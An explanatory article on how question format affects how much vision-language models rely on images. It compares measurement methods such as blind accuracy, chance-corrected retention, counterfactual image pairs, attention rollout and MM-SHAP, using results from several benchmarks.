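# Does the question format change how much multimodal models rely on the image? Yes-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions compared

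## What are the three question formats, and what does relying on the image mean?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a street, it can read the shop signs, count the bicycles or describe the scene. Visual question answering is the task of answering questions about an image, and much of what researchers know about these models comes from testing them on it.

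A yes-no question allows two answers, while a multiple-choice question lists the allowed answers and the model picks one. Both are closed questions, meaning they have a fixed set of allowed answers. In an open-ended question, the model answers in its own words. These formats have long been used side by side. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which proposed free-form questions about images as a research task, offered every question in two versions, one open-ended and one with 18 candidate answers. About 38% of its questions on photographs had "yes" or "no" as the answer.

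Closed answers are much easier to score than open-ended ones, so it would be convenient if the question format didn't change how much models rely on the image. Knowing roughly how a model gets from the image to its answer helps explain why it might.

### From picture to answer

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers, so an image has to be converted into vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook, describes the usual steps. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projection layer then converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. One popular design places the resulting image tokens before the question, and the language model processes them all as a single sequence. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi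 and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among the models that project images this way. Other models, such as Flamingo, keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and add special layers that let the text positions draw on them.

An image usually makes up most of a multimodal model's input, but its share of the input doesn't show how much it contributes to the answer. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use one token for each 28-by-28-pixel block, so a 1000-by-1000-pixel image takes 1,296 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain. A short question adds perhaps a dozen tokens.

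The contributions depend on attention. In each layer of the model, every position in the sequence takes in a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions. The weights add up to one, and the model computes them afresh for every input. Image attention is the share of that weight that goes to the image when the model produces its answer. The answer itself comes out one token at a time. If v stands for the image tokens, q for the question and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, then

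p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | v, q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. In the standard version of the single-sequence design, each position can use information only from the positions before it. The image comes first, so changing the question from open-ended to yes-no cannot change the image tokens, only what later positions take from them.

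Information from the image can also reach the answer indirectly. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, gave a model counting questions and blocked attention from the answer positions to the image tokens. Short, direct answers lost no accuracy. When they instead blocked attention from the question positions to the image tokens, starting in the earlier layers, accuracy fell. The visual information had evidently passed into the question tokens before the answer began. A model can therefore depend on the image even if it pays little attention to it while writing the answer.

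### One fact in three formats

A photograph might show several people in helmets, with a light blue helmet in the middle. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the helmet and its colours as an example in *Tinted Frames* when they instructed GPT-5.1 to rewrite questions from one format into another.

| Format | Question | Candidate answers in the wording | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
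| Yes-no | Is the helmet in the middle light blue? | One | 50% |
| Multiple choice | What color is the helmet in the middle: light blue, red, yellow or green? | Four | 25% |
| Open-ended | What color is the helmet in the middle? | None | No fixed rate |

These are matched questions: versions of one question in different formats, about the same fact in the same image.

The yes-no version supplies a candidate answer, which the model only has to accept or reject. It also requires less information, since a model can correctly answer "no" to "Is the helmet in the middle red?" without naming the colour. A test still needs some questions whose correct answer is "no", because otherwise a model with a yes bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, could score 100%.

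The four-option version lists the right answer with three wrong ones. A model can reach the right answer by elimination, or by choosing whichever of the four colours is most common for helmets. The question's difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options. Light blue is easy to tell from red, yellow and green, but would be harder to tell from turquoise. When the original question had no wrong options, Fan and colleagues asked for easy ones.

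The open-ended version offers no candidate answer, but even it contains hints. Its wording implies that there are helmets and that one of them is in the middle, and the word "color" narrows the answer to a dozen or so common words.

Matching questions across formats is hard because a rewrite can change the subject. Fan and colleagues give the example of "What color is the cake?" becoming "Is the candy purple?", which is about a different object. They had people check samples of the rewritten questions, and the checkers judged 92% to 97% of the answers correct, depending on the direction of the rewrite. That is good enough for comparing averages, but a difference of two or three points between formats could come from bad rewrites alone.

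### Short answers and long answers

"Open-ended" covers two rather different tasks, one of which is to give a short answer. Test designers often request this with an instruction attached to the question. *Youtu-VL* (2026) lists "Answer the question with a single word or phrase" as a typical instruction for open-ended questions, and "Please answer yes or no" for yes-no questions. The original visual questions mostly called for short answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that 89% of the answers people gave about photographs were a single word, and they could score a model by checking whether at least three of ten people had given exactly the same answer as the model.

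A long-form answer is a description or an explanation, such as the reply to "Describe this picture." It contains many statements and has no single correct wording, so someone has to check each statement or automate the checking. When the model generates the fiftieth token, it conditions on the 49 tokens it has already written as well as on the image, and those tokens can carry forward visual details or an early mistake.

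Osaka and colleagues found such a difference in their counting tasks. Direct answers stayed accurate when the model lost access to the image while answering, but losing access reduced accuracy when the model was told to reason step by step before giving the count. Step-by-step counting is not the same as describing a scene, and the direct and step-by-step answers differed in content as well as length. Still, the finding makes results on one-word answers a poor guide to results on descriptions.

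Length is also separate from openness. A model can write a page of reasoning and then pick option B.

### Right without the image, wrong with it

A language model can correctly answer "What color is the banana?" without the photograph because most bananas are yellow. A model's language prior is what it can guess from the words alone.

People have language priors too. Agrawal and colleagues had people answer the questions in their dataset without seeing the images. They correctly answered 67.6% of the yes-no questions and about 21% of the questions that called for neither a yes-no answer nor a number. With the images, the figures were 95.8% and 72.7%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-no questions right, and the two groups of questions were about different facts, so these results don't prove that yes-no questions need the image less.

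Current models have trained on far more text than earlier ones and can guess more answers without the image. *DatBench* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) tested 27 models on standard questions with the images removed. Asked "What color is the toilet?", a model answered white, reasoning that most toilets are. Asked how many stages there are in the development of a mosquito, a model answered four, which is general knowledge. Over 70% of the questions in VQA-v2, a successor to the 2015 dataset, could be answered without the image. Any single model would answer fewer, because for open-ended sets *DatBench* counted a question as answerable if even one of the 27 models got it right.

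*MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy from text alone on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found very little guessing on images and questions taken from 21 public benchmarks. Six small open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. How often models can answer from text alone therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, so one benchmark is not enough to show that models ignore images in general.

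Image reliance is how far a model's answer depends on what the image shows. Changing the image while keeping the question the same reveals this dependence. Suppose a model is asked what color the banana is and answers "yellow" for a photograph of a yellow banana. If it still answers "yellow" when the photograph is replaced with one of a green banana, its first answer was correct but did not depend on the photograph.

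A model can also rely on the image and still be wrong, though this case gets less notice. Suppose the model answers "red" to the helmet question because the person standing next to the middle one has a red helmet. If we repaint that neighbour's helmet green, the answer changes to "green". Both answers are wrong, and both errors come from the image. Osaka and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately. While a model was partway through answering a counting question, they replaced its stored image information with that from a different picture, and the answers shifted towards the count in the other picture. Such an answer is wrong for the original question, but it shows that the model was using the image information.

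Accuracy therefore does not measure how much a model relies on the image. As Singla and colleagues point out, a model can score high either by using the image or by getting the answer from the text alone. A model that scores low may have ignored the image or misread it.

### Two claims about format

*Tinted Frames* makes the most direct claim that closed questions lead models to use the image less. Fan and colleagues report that models attend less to the image when a question is worded as yes-no or multiple-choice than when the same question is open-ended, and they blame this for some of the errors models make on closed questions. This is plausible because a language prior may be enough to choose between answers already given in the question. But the opposite is about as plausible, because a candidate answer gives the model something specific to check in the image, as in "Is the helmet in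 the middle light blue?"

A difference in accuracy between formats cannot establish whether models rely on the image more in one format than in another. When the DatologyAI Team removed the answer options from AI2D and had the models answer freely, average accuracy dropped from 77.56% to 40.53%. The options may have let models answer without the diagrams, but a harder format also lowers accuracy for people who are looking at the image. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on the same questions with two options and with the original sets of up to five. The larger sets lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, mostly because guesses were less likely to be right. People who read the question first and viewed the image at their own pace scored 73.6% where chance was 50%, and 57.8% where chance was about 25%. Both results are a little under halfway between chance and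 a perfect score.

The second claim is that hallucination scores depend on the format of the test. Object hallucination means stating or agreeing that an object is in the image when it is not. Suppose there is no bicycle in the helmet photograph. In a yes-no test, the model is given the question "Is there a bicycle?" and a "yes" counts as a hallucination. In a test based on free description, the bicycle counts only if the model mentions it unprompted. The same model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other. This could happen even if the model relied on the image equally in both, for instance because of yes bias, so the second claim might hold even if the first is false.

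Both claims matter because many widely used benchmarks contain only one format. POPE, MME and HallusionBench, three common tests for hallucination, consist of yes-no questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) notes that researchers report many benchmarks in multiple-choice form, while users typically need free-form answers.

*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that asking about the same farm images in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form lowered accuracy by 12 to 28 points. The format also affected how tasks ranked by difficulty, with plant disease identification the easiest in multiple choice but only the second easiest in open-ended form. Some of the drop may come from scoring, since a model can describe a disease correctly without using the dataset's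 name for it.

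## How is reliance on the image measured across formats?

Accuracy alone can't measure how much a model relies on the image, so researchers remove or change the image, or examine the model's internal workings as it answers. They mostly use four measures. Each has weaknesses that affect some question formats more than others, and these effects can be mistaken for differences in image reliance.

### Removing the image

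The most common test is to ask every question twice, once with the image and once without. Accuracy without the image is called blind accuracy. Kang and colleagues ran this test on 960 questions. They withheld the image from models that accept text alone and showed a uniform mid-gray picture to models that require an image. Accuracy was 57% to 94% with the images and 49% to 60% without them.

The obvious summary is the raw ratio, blind accuracy divided by accuracy with the image. The trouble is that both figures include lucky guesses, and a yes-no test produces many more of those than an open-ended one. Chance-corrected blind retention subtracts them:

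(blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

The measure is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains without the image. Chance accuracy is 1/k for a question with k options, averaged over the test, and zero for an open-ended question.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used this formula to audit Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model. Two of their tests were BLINK, which covers visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which consists of maths problems with diagrams. The raw ratios, 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse, made the model's reliance on the images look similarly low in both tests, but corrected retention was 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse. On BLINK, the model scored 49.3% with the images and 40.9% without them, and guessing alone would give 37.7%, so it kept only about 3 of its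 12 points above chance. On MathVerse, it scored 46.5% with the images and 39.4% without them, and chance was 26.0%, so it kept about 13 of 20 points.

The correction matters even more when comparing formats. In this invented example, a model answers matched questions in all three:

| Format | With the image | Without it | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | 80% | 60% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
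| Four options | 60% | 35% | 25% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Open-ended | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The raw ratios suggest that the model relies on the image far less for yes-no questions than for open-ended ones. After correction for guessing, the three formats have similar ratios, so guessing explains most of the apparent difference. The remaining gap of 0.08 could easily be noise, because with 1,000 questions per format, sampling error on the yes-no figure alone would be roughly ±0.1.

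The correction is exact if the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Suppose it knows a fraction q of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then q + (1 − q) × chance, so its accuracy above chance is q × (1 − chance). The factor (1 − chance) is the same with and without the image, so it cancels, leaving the fraction known without the image divided by the fraction known with it. But real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options will get half of those questions right by guessing, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as known answers.

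Scaling the loss differently can reverse the comparison. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) measures how much accuracy a model loses without the right image and scales that loss in two ways. Dividing it by the model's accuracy with the image gives one minus the raw ratio. Dividing it by the distance between a trivial baseline and a perfect score gives 0.40 for the invented yes-no questions, 0.33 for the four-option questions and 0.30 for the open-ended ones. By this second calculation, yes-no answers depend on the image most, but only because the invented model is better at yes-no questions and so has more accuracy to lose. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that this version mixes reliance with ability. Retention is therefore the safer choice when formats differ in difficulty, though readers can calculate either measure if a study publishes both accuracies and the baseline.

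### When chance is the wrong baseline

For yes-no questions, 50% is the right baseline only if half the correct answers are "yes". If 70% are, a model that answers "yes" to everything when it has no image scores 70% without using any information about individual questions. If it scores 80% with the image, the formula still gives a retention of 0.67. A constant-answer baseline corrects this by using the highest score possible from giving every question the same answer. Here that baseline is 70%, so retention is zero.

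Some models do the opposite and answer "no" when the image is missing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested a range of models on 300 yes-no questions, half of which had the correct answer "yes". Without the image, several models answered "no" to every question and so scored 50%. On a test where 40% of the correct answers were "no", the same behaviour would score 40% and retention would be negative.

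Results on HallusionBench show how much retention depends on the assumed chance level. Ye and colleagues' model scored 59.8% with the images and 47.5% without. Retention is 0.79 if the answers are treated as free-form, with a chance level of zero, but −0.26 if they are treated as yes-no, with a chance level of 50%. The second figure, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.04, is closer to the truth because the questions allow only "yes" or "no". There is therefore no sign that the model could answer these questions without the images.

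Open-ended questions have no fixed guessing rate, but some answers are more common than others. Gat and colleagues note that the usual answer to a "how many" question is "two". If 8% of the open-ended questions in the invented example shared an answer, a model could score 8% by repeating it. Corrected retention would then fall from 0.25 to 0.06, and the gap between yes-no and open-ended questions would reappear. A baseline that used the most common answer to each type of question, such as "two" for counts and "white" for colours, would be higher still. But answering "two" because the question begins with "how many" is relying on a language prior, which is what a blind test should detect. Researchers have to judge how much of it to subtract, and the comparison is fair only if they make the same choice for every format.

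The ratio also becomes unreliable when a model barely beats chance with the image. On one multiple-choice set, Ye and colleagues found that InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with the images, where chance was 26.8%. Its corrected retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5, which is too wide to be useful. Gemma-3 scored below chance even with the images, so its ratio was undefined.

A model can fall below chance by giving answers that don't fit the format, such as a sentence instead of a letter. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), one model lost 65.6 points of accuracy without the image, but part of that loss came from invalid answers. Closed questions are especially prone to this problem, so it helps to count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

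Pooling several models increases the share of questions that can be answered correctly by guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counted the questions that at least one of five models got right without the image. The figure for yes-no questions was 86%, but this doesn't show that the images hardly matter, because five models guessing independently at random would reach 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%.

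### A missing image is an unusual input

A question such as "What color is the helmet in the middle?" is strange without an image, so a model's response to it may not show what the model does when the image is present. In *Seeing without Looking*, LLaVA scored 94% with normal images, 88% with images half blacked out and 78% with three quarters blacked out. With no image, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%, so the drop from 78% to 50% reflects a default answer as well as lost information.

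This default also makes some yes-no questions look as if they don't need the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, describe the problem for models that judge whether a caption fits a picture. A model may look at a photograph of a dog and correctly reject a caption about a cat. It still rejects the caption when the photograph is removed, so the test detects no contribution from the image. The same can happen with "Is there a bicycle?" when the answer is "no".

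Other models answer as though the image were there. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models without an image described one that would support their chosen answer, and that these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised their accuracy, which suggests that they had learned patterns in the test itself. A model may therefore score higher without the image than it would by deliberately guessing, and we can't conclude from that score that it ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model gives no outward sign when it ignores an image, and that comparing its answers with and without the image is only a proxy for reliance.

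Measured reliance on the image also depends on how researchers remove it. On a set of geometry problems, Ye and colleagues' 3B model scored 17.5% with the diagrams, 9.0% with a gray canvas in their place and 6.8% with no image. It therefore retained 51% of its accuracy with the gray canvas and 39% with no image.

Gat and colleagues gave the model a real image drawn at random from another question instead of a blank one, and repeated this five times per question. However, the borrowed image sometimes supports the same answer as the original. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these images and those that support a different answer push the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out. This matters most for yes-no questions, because two images are more likely to share an answer when there are only two possible answers.

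All these tests also fail to distinguish questions that don't need the image from questions that are too hard for the model. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reading the resting-potential points off a graph of a nerve signal. The graph is essential, but a model that reads charts badly will fail with or without it, so the test will show no benefit from the image.

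One remedy is to compare probabilities, which can change even when the answer is wrong both times. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, took the answer a model gave with the real image and calculated how likely the same answer would be with the image fully blurred:

log P(answer | image, question) − log P(answer | blurred image, question)

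Guessing affects this measure too. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 1 with the image and divides probability equally among the possible answers without it. The difference is log 2, or 0.69, for a yes-no question and log 4, or 1.39, for a question with four options. It can be far larger for an open-ended question, even though the model depends completely on the image in each case. The measure also depends on answer length, because the value for a whole answer is the sum of the values for its tokens.

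### Changing one fact in the image

Counterfactual image pairs measure reliance on the image without using a blank image. Researchers make two versions of a picture that differ in one fact, ask the same question about both, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Ye and colleagues made such pairs from plots of labelled points. In one plot the lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1), and in the other it is at (6, −1). The model is asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point and must answer −1 for the first plot and 6 for the second.

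If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a and b are the two versions, then

pair accuracy = the average of C(a) × C(b) over all pairs.

The question is the same both times, so a model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer twice. At most one of the two can be right, so at least one C in every pair is zero, and so is the product. *Beyond Correct Answers* found this pattern with two-option questions. Without the images, four models got exactly half of the single answers right and no complete pairs.

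Pairs work for any question format, so they are useful for comparing formats. The model must answer deterministically, though, because a blind model that picks "yes" or "no" at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average, and one that picks at random among k options gets 1/k² of them.

Dependence on the image can also show up on pairs when it doesn't on ordinary questions. In Ye and colleagues' audit, Gemma-3 without images kept about 73% of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions but scored zero on their coordinate pairs.

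A low pair score, however, doesn't show that a model ignored the image, since a model that misreads an axis also fails. On pairs that named the point and asked for its coordinate, the 3B model scored 45.5% and the 7B version 76.8%. Pair accuracy also drops faster than single-answer accuracy because both answers must be right. If a model gets 90% of single answers right and its errors are independent, it gets 81% of pairs right, while at 70% it gets only 49%. A harder format will therefore produce lower pair accuracy even with equal reliance on the image. It helps to record whether the answer changed at all because, with deterministic answers, a change from one wrong answer to another still shows that the edit influenced the model.

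The edit must not leave other clues, so Ye and colleagues checked whether simple classifiers could use features such as file size and image statistics to tell the twins apart. They also made pairs in which the picture changed but the right answer didn't, to catch models that react to any change. A blind model can pass those, so it is guaranteed a zero score only on pairs with different answers. Plots are easy to edit this cleanly, but it is harder to repaint one helmet in a crowded photograph without changing anything else.

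### Following the attention

A model has several sets of attention weights in each of its many layers, so measuring attention to the image requires combining them. A plain average misses indirect routes from the image to the answer, such as through the question tokens.

Attention rollout, which Fan and colleagues used, follows these routes by multiplying the weights from one layer to the next. If W is the table of attention weights in a layer and I is the identity matrix, the calculation starts with

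A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

The second half is there because each position also carries its own vector forward. The accumulated result R after layer l is

R(l) = N(A(l) · diag(S)) · R(l−1), with R(0) = I.

S corrects for a token's position in the sequence, because more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. N rescales each row to sum to one.

An invented two-layer example, leaving out S, shows the effect. In each layer, the question gives 30% of its attention to the image and the rest to itself, while the answer gives 10% to the image, 60% to the question and 30% to itself. Mixing in the identity matrix halves the answer's direct weight on the image to 5% per layer. Over both layers, however, the answer's total weight on the image is 12.75%, including 4.5 percentage points that come through the question.

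Fan and colleagues add up the attention weights from the answer tokens to all the image tokens and call the total "visual energy". They also measure how much of this attention falls inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the object the question is about. This second measure can distinguish a model that attends to the helmet from one that attends to the sky, which the total cannot do.

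Both measures need care when comparing formats. Attention weights add up to one, so the four colours listed in a multiple-choice question take up some of the weight that could otherwise go to the image. Some decline in the image's share could therefore come from the extra words alone.

### Does attention show what the model uses?

An attention weight shows how much of a vector gets mixed in, but even a small amount can have a large effect. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this to a pinch of salt changing the taste of a dish. Conversely, some image tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of weight while carrying little meaning. Attention weights also have no negative values, so they can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

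Knockout tests, which block attention between chosen tokens, show that direct attention weights can be misleading. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) ran them on models judging whether a request was safe, using pairs of images that led to different verdicts. Blocking the final position from attending to any image token left at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts intact. Blocking the text after the image from attending to the image tokens left only 24% to 56%. As with the short answers in Osaka and colleagues' counting tasks, the image affected the output, but direct attention to it had little effect. Rollout would capture some of this indirect flow, but it still adds up weights and ignores what the vectors contain.

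Attention inside the box is also an imperfect measure because a model may get information about the target object from outside it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how models tell which of two coloured squares is on the left. Swapping the internal vectors for the squares alone did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the vectors for strips of the surrounding background did. *Where To Look?* (2026) likewise found image tokens that strongly affected the output but did not consistently lie on the target object.

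However, *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) used attention to identify when the image's influence fades during a long answer. Deleting all the image tokens at different points in the answer confirmed the pattern.

Lower attention to the image on closed questions might just mean that they require less of it, so Fan and colleagues raised it towards its open-ended level and measured accuracy again. On a set of about 300 questions about fine detail, yes-no accuracy rose by 2.7 points, or about eight questions, and multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.6 points. On 10,000 more general questions, the gain was only about 0.2 points, but shifting attention into the target's box, without raising the total, added about 1.3 points.

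These results show that attention can affect answers, and that where a model attends may matter more than how much. But they don't establish that attention measures reliance, because a model that answers a yes-no question correctly with half as much attention to the image may depend on the image just as much. Evidence that reliance differs would be stronger if it combined a difference in attention with a test of whether changing the image changes the answer.

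*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that knockouts reveal the damage from blocking a route, but not whether the model normally uses that route. It therefore adds causal patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors with those from a different input to see whether the answer changes to match that input. Osaka and colleagues use this kind of test when they swap stored image information.

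### Dividing the credit between image and text

MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2022, estimates what proportion of a prediction comes from the text and what proportion from the image. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for fairly dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the text tokens and image patches, and the result is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

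To find the contribution of token j, researchers hide different subsets of the n tokens and measure how much adding j changes the probability, val. With S as the set of other tokens left visible,

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S with j) − val(S) ].

The image's share then comes from the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

V-SHAP = Σ|φ| for the image / (Σ|φ| for the image + Σ|φ| for the text).

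In an invented example with two players, the image and the question, a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.05 with neither, 0.15 with only the image, 0.45 with only the question and 0.85 with both. The image contributes 0.10 when added first and 0.40 when added second, for an average of 0.25. The same calculation gives the question 0.55. These averages add up to 0.80, the whole increase from 0.05 to 0.85. The image's share is therefore 31%.

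Because the method uses probabilities, it works for wrong answers as well as right ones. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so researchers have to sample them. Each sample contains masked words and blacked-out patches, so the problem of testing the model on unusual inputs remains.

The original version was for models that produce a single score. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended it to models that write answers. They calculated the contributions to each output token, rescaled them so that their sizes add up to one, and averaged over the answer. In a long answer, this averaging gives a word such as "the" as much influence on the result as the name of an object. The calculations took minutes per example, and they generally used 100 examples from each dataset.

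A model can depend heavily on the image even when the image's share is small, and assuming otherwise is the most common misreading. When Parcalabescu and Frank had four models choose which of two captions fitted a photograph, the models were right 99% to 100% of the time, yet the image's share was 4% to 13%. Chance was 50%, and the right caption was equally likely to be A or B, so such scores are hard to explain unless the models used the photographs. The text's share was larger because the model needs the text to know what the task is and that the answer should be a letter. Adding options or instructions can therefore increase the text's share even if the image still determines which option the model picks.

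## Do closed questions survive the removal of the image better than open ones?

Multiple-choice questions often survive the removal of the image better than open-ended ones. In current tests, yes-no questions mostly don't once we correct for guessing. But results vary widely within each format. Without the image, models lose all their above-chance accuracy on some multiple-choice sets and lose fairly little on some open-ended ones, so how people write and select the questions seems to matter more than the format.

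### The 2015 baselines

When Agrawal and colleagues introduced their dataset, they also trained models that received only the question. One of these scored 48.8% when it answered freely and 54.8% when it chose from 18 candidate answers, so the closed version looks easier to answer without the image.

The model was trained to score the 1,000 most common answers in the dataset from the words of the question, and it did not take the 18 candidates as input. In the open-ended task it gave the top-scoring answer of the 1,000, and in the multiple-choice task it gave the top-scoring answer among the 18. The extra six points came entirely from ruling out answers that weren't listed. A model with the image gets the same kind of help, so the fair comparison is between a text-only model and a similar one that has the image.

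Agrawal and colleagues trained their strongest model in both versions. The baseline below always gives the most common answer to each type of question or, in multiple choice, the candidate closest in meaning to that answer. "Other" questions call for neither a yes-no answer nor a number.

| Questions | Task | Text only | With the image | Baseline | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | Open-ended | 78.4% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 0.78 |
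| Yes-no | Multiple choice | 78.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 0.78 |
| Other | Open-ended | 30.0% | 43.1% | 9.4% | 0.61 |
| Other | Multiple choice | 41.1% | 53.0% | 13.3% | 0.70 |

The text-only version here is a separate model rather than the same model without the image, so retention has a slightly different meaning. It measures how much of the task a model could learn from text.

The "other" questions allow a matched comparison, since the same models answered the same questions in both tasks. Providing a list of answers raised the retained share from 0.61 to 0.70, even though the list included wrong answers from people who hadn't seen the image, which Agrawal and colleagues added to make guessing harder. The list made no difference for yes-no questions. It always included "yes" and "no", and the wording of the question already called for one of them.

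The gap between yes-no questions and the rest is larger, but the two groups contain different questions. The image added only two points on yes-no questions. In a breakdown by opening words, a model scored 70.8% without the image and 69.9% with it on questions beginning "Is the". On "What color" questions, the image raised accuracy from 33.4% to 43.5%.

In 2016, three of the same researchers reported that some models kept the same answer to a yes-no question across many different images. The data made this more likely. About 59% of people's yes-no answers were "yes", and a model that always said "yes" scored 71%, because an answer earned full credit if three of the ten people had given it. These models were far weaker than current ones, so the high retention on yes-no questions in 2015 may not hold today.

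### Mixed-format tests of a current model

Several newer benchmarks contain both multiple-choice and free-form questions. Ye and colleagues reported the two separately when they audited Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| Question set | Format | With the image | Without it | Chance | Corrected retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | Multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
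| MathVerse | Free-form | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.46) |
| MathVista | Multiple choice | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| MathVista | Free-form | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| MMMU | Free-form | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.50 (0.00 to 1.00) |

On the two maths sets, the model kept about twice as large a share of its accuracy without the images on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones, and the intervals don't overlap. MMMU had only 62 free-form questions, which is too few to compare the formats. The model answered six of them correctly with the images and three without.

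This is the best current evidence that closed questions survive the removal of the image better, but the closed and open questions aren't matched. The free-form questions in MathVerse were much harder for this model, which got about 97 of 1,755 right with the diagrams and 33 without. The few it got right may be unusual. Partial knowledge also inflates corrected retention only on questions with options, because the model can rule some of them out.

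The same audit includes multiple-choice sets on which accuracy fell to about chance without the image. On MMStar, it fell from 55.4% to 26.1%, where chance was 26.9%. On MMVP, which has two options per question, it fell from 66.0% to exactly 50%, although with only 300 questions the interval for retention is wide, from −0.42 to 0.34. The MMStar result is expected because, as Singla and colleagues note, the benchmark's creators filtered out questions that models could solve without an image.

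### Yes-no, multiple choice and open-ended questions in Polish

Larger and newer models show a different pattern. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language on 1,117 images, with similar numbers of yes-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Each cell below gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

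| Model | Multiple choice | Yes-no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 65.9% → 29.1% | 83.9% → 54.2% | 64.5% → 12.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 64.1% → 24.1% | 80.5% → 54.1% | 55.7% → 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% → 24.0% | 78.7% → 52.2% | 56.6% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% → 4.4% | 80.5% → 48.3% | 54.9% → 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.5% → 11.8% | 76.9% → 50.7% | 42.5% → 1.8% |
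| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.3% → 19.0% | 77.6% → 50.0% | 51.9% → 9.8% |

Yes-no questions have the highest blind scores, but these are close to the 50% that guessing would give. Corrected retention ranges from −0.06 to 0.13 for yes-no questions and from 0.02 to 0.19 for open-ended ones. It is lower for yes-no questions in five of the six models and almost equal in the sixth. There is no sign here that yes-no questions are easier to answer without the image.

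Multiple choice is harder to judge because of an unusual scoring rule. Kołos and colleagues asked each question several times, shifting the options by one place each time, and gave credit only if the model chose the right answer in every arrangement. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, chance of getting credit, and such guessing would score 0.38% across the test. Against that baseline, retention is 0.07 to 0.44, clearly higher than in the other formats.

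But a model without the image needn't guess again each time the options are rearranged. Suppose it arbitrarily prefers "Kraków" to the other cities listed and chooses it wherever it appears. It then gives the same answer in every arrangement and, on a four-option question, has a one-in-four chance of full credit. PoVisLE's questions have 4.29 options on average, so a model with stable but uninformed preferences would score at least 23%. GPT-5.4 and the thinking version of Gemma 4 scored 24% without the images, and three of the other models scored less. Only the thinking version of Qwen3.5 was noticeably higher, at 29%. With 23% as the baseline, that model's retention falls from 0.44 to 0.14, and the multiple-choice advantage largely disappears.

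The right baseline depends on whether such preferences are language priors, which are right more often than chance, or only match the correct answers by luck. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

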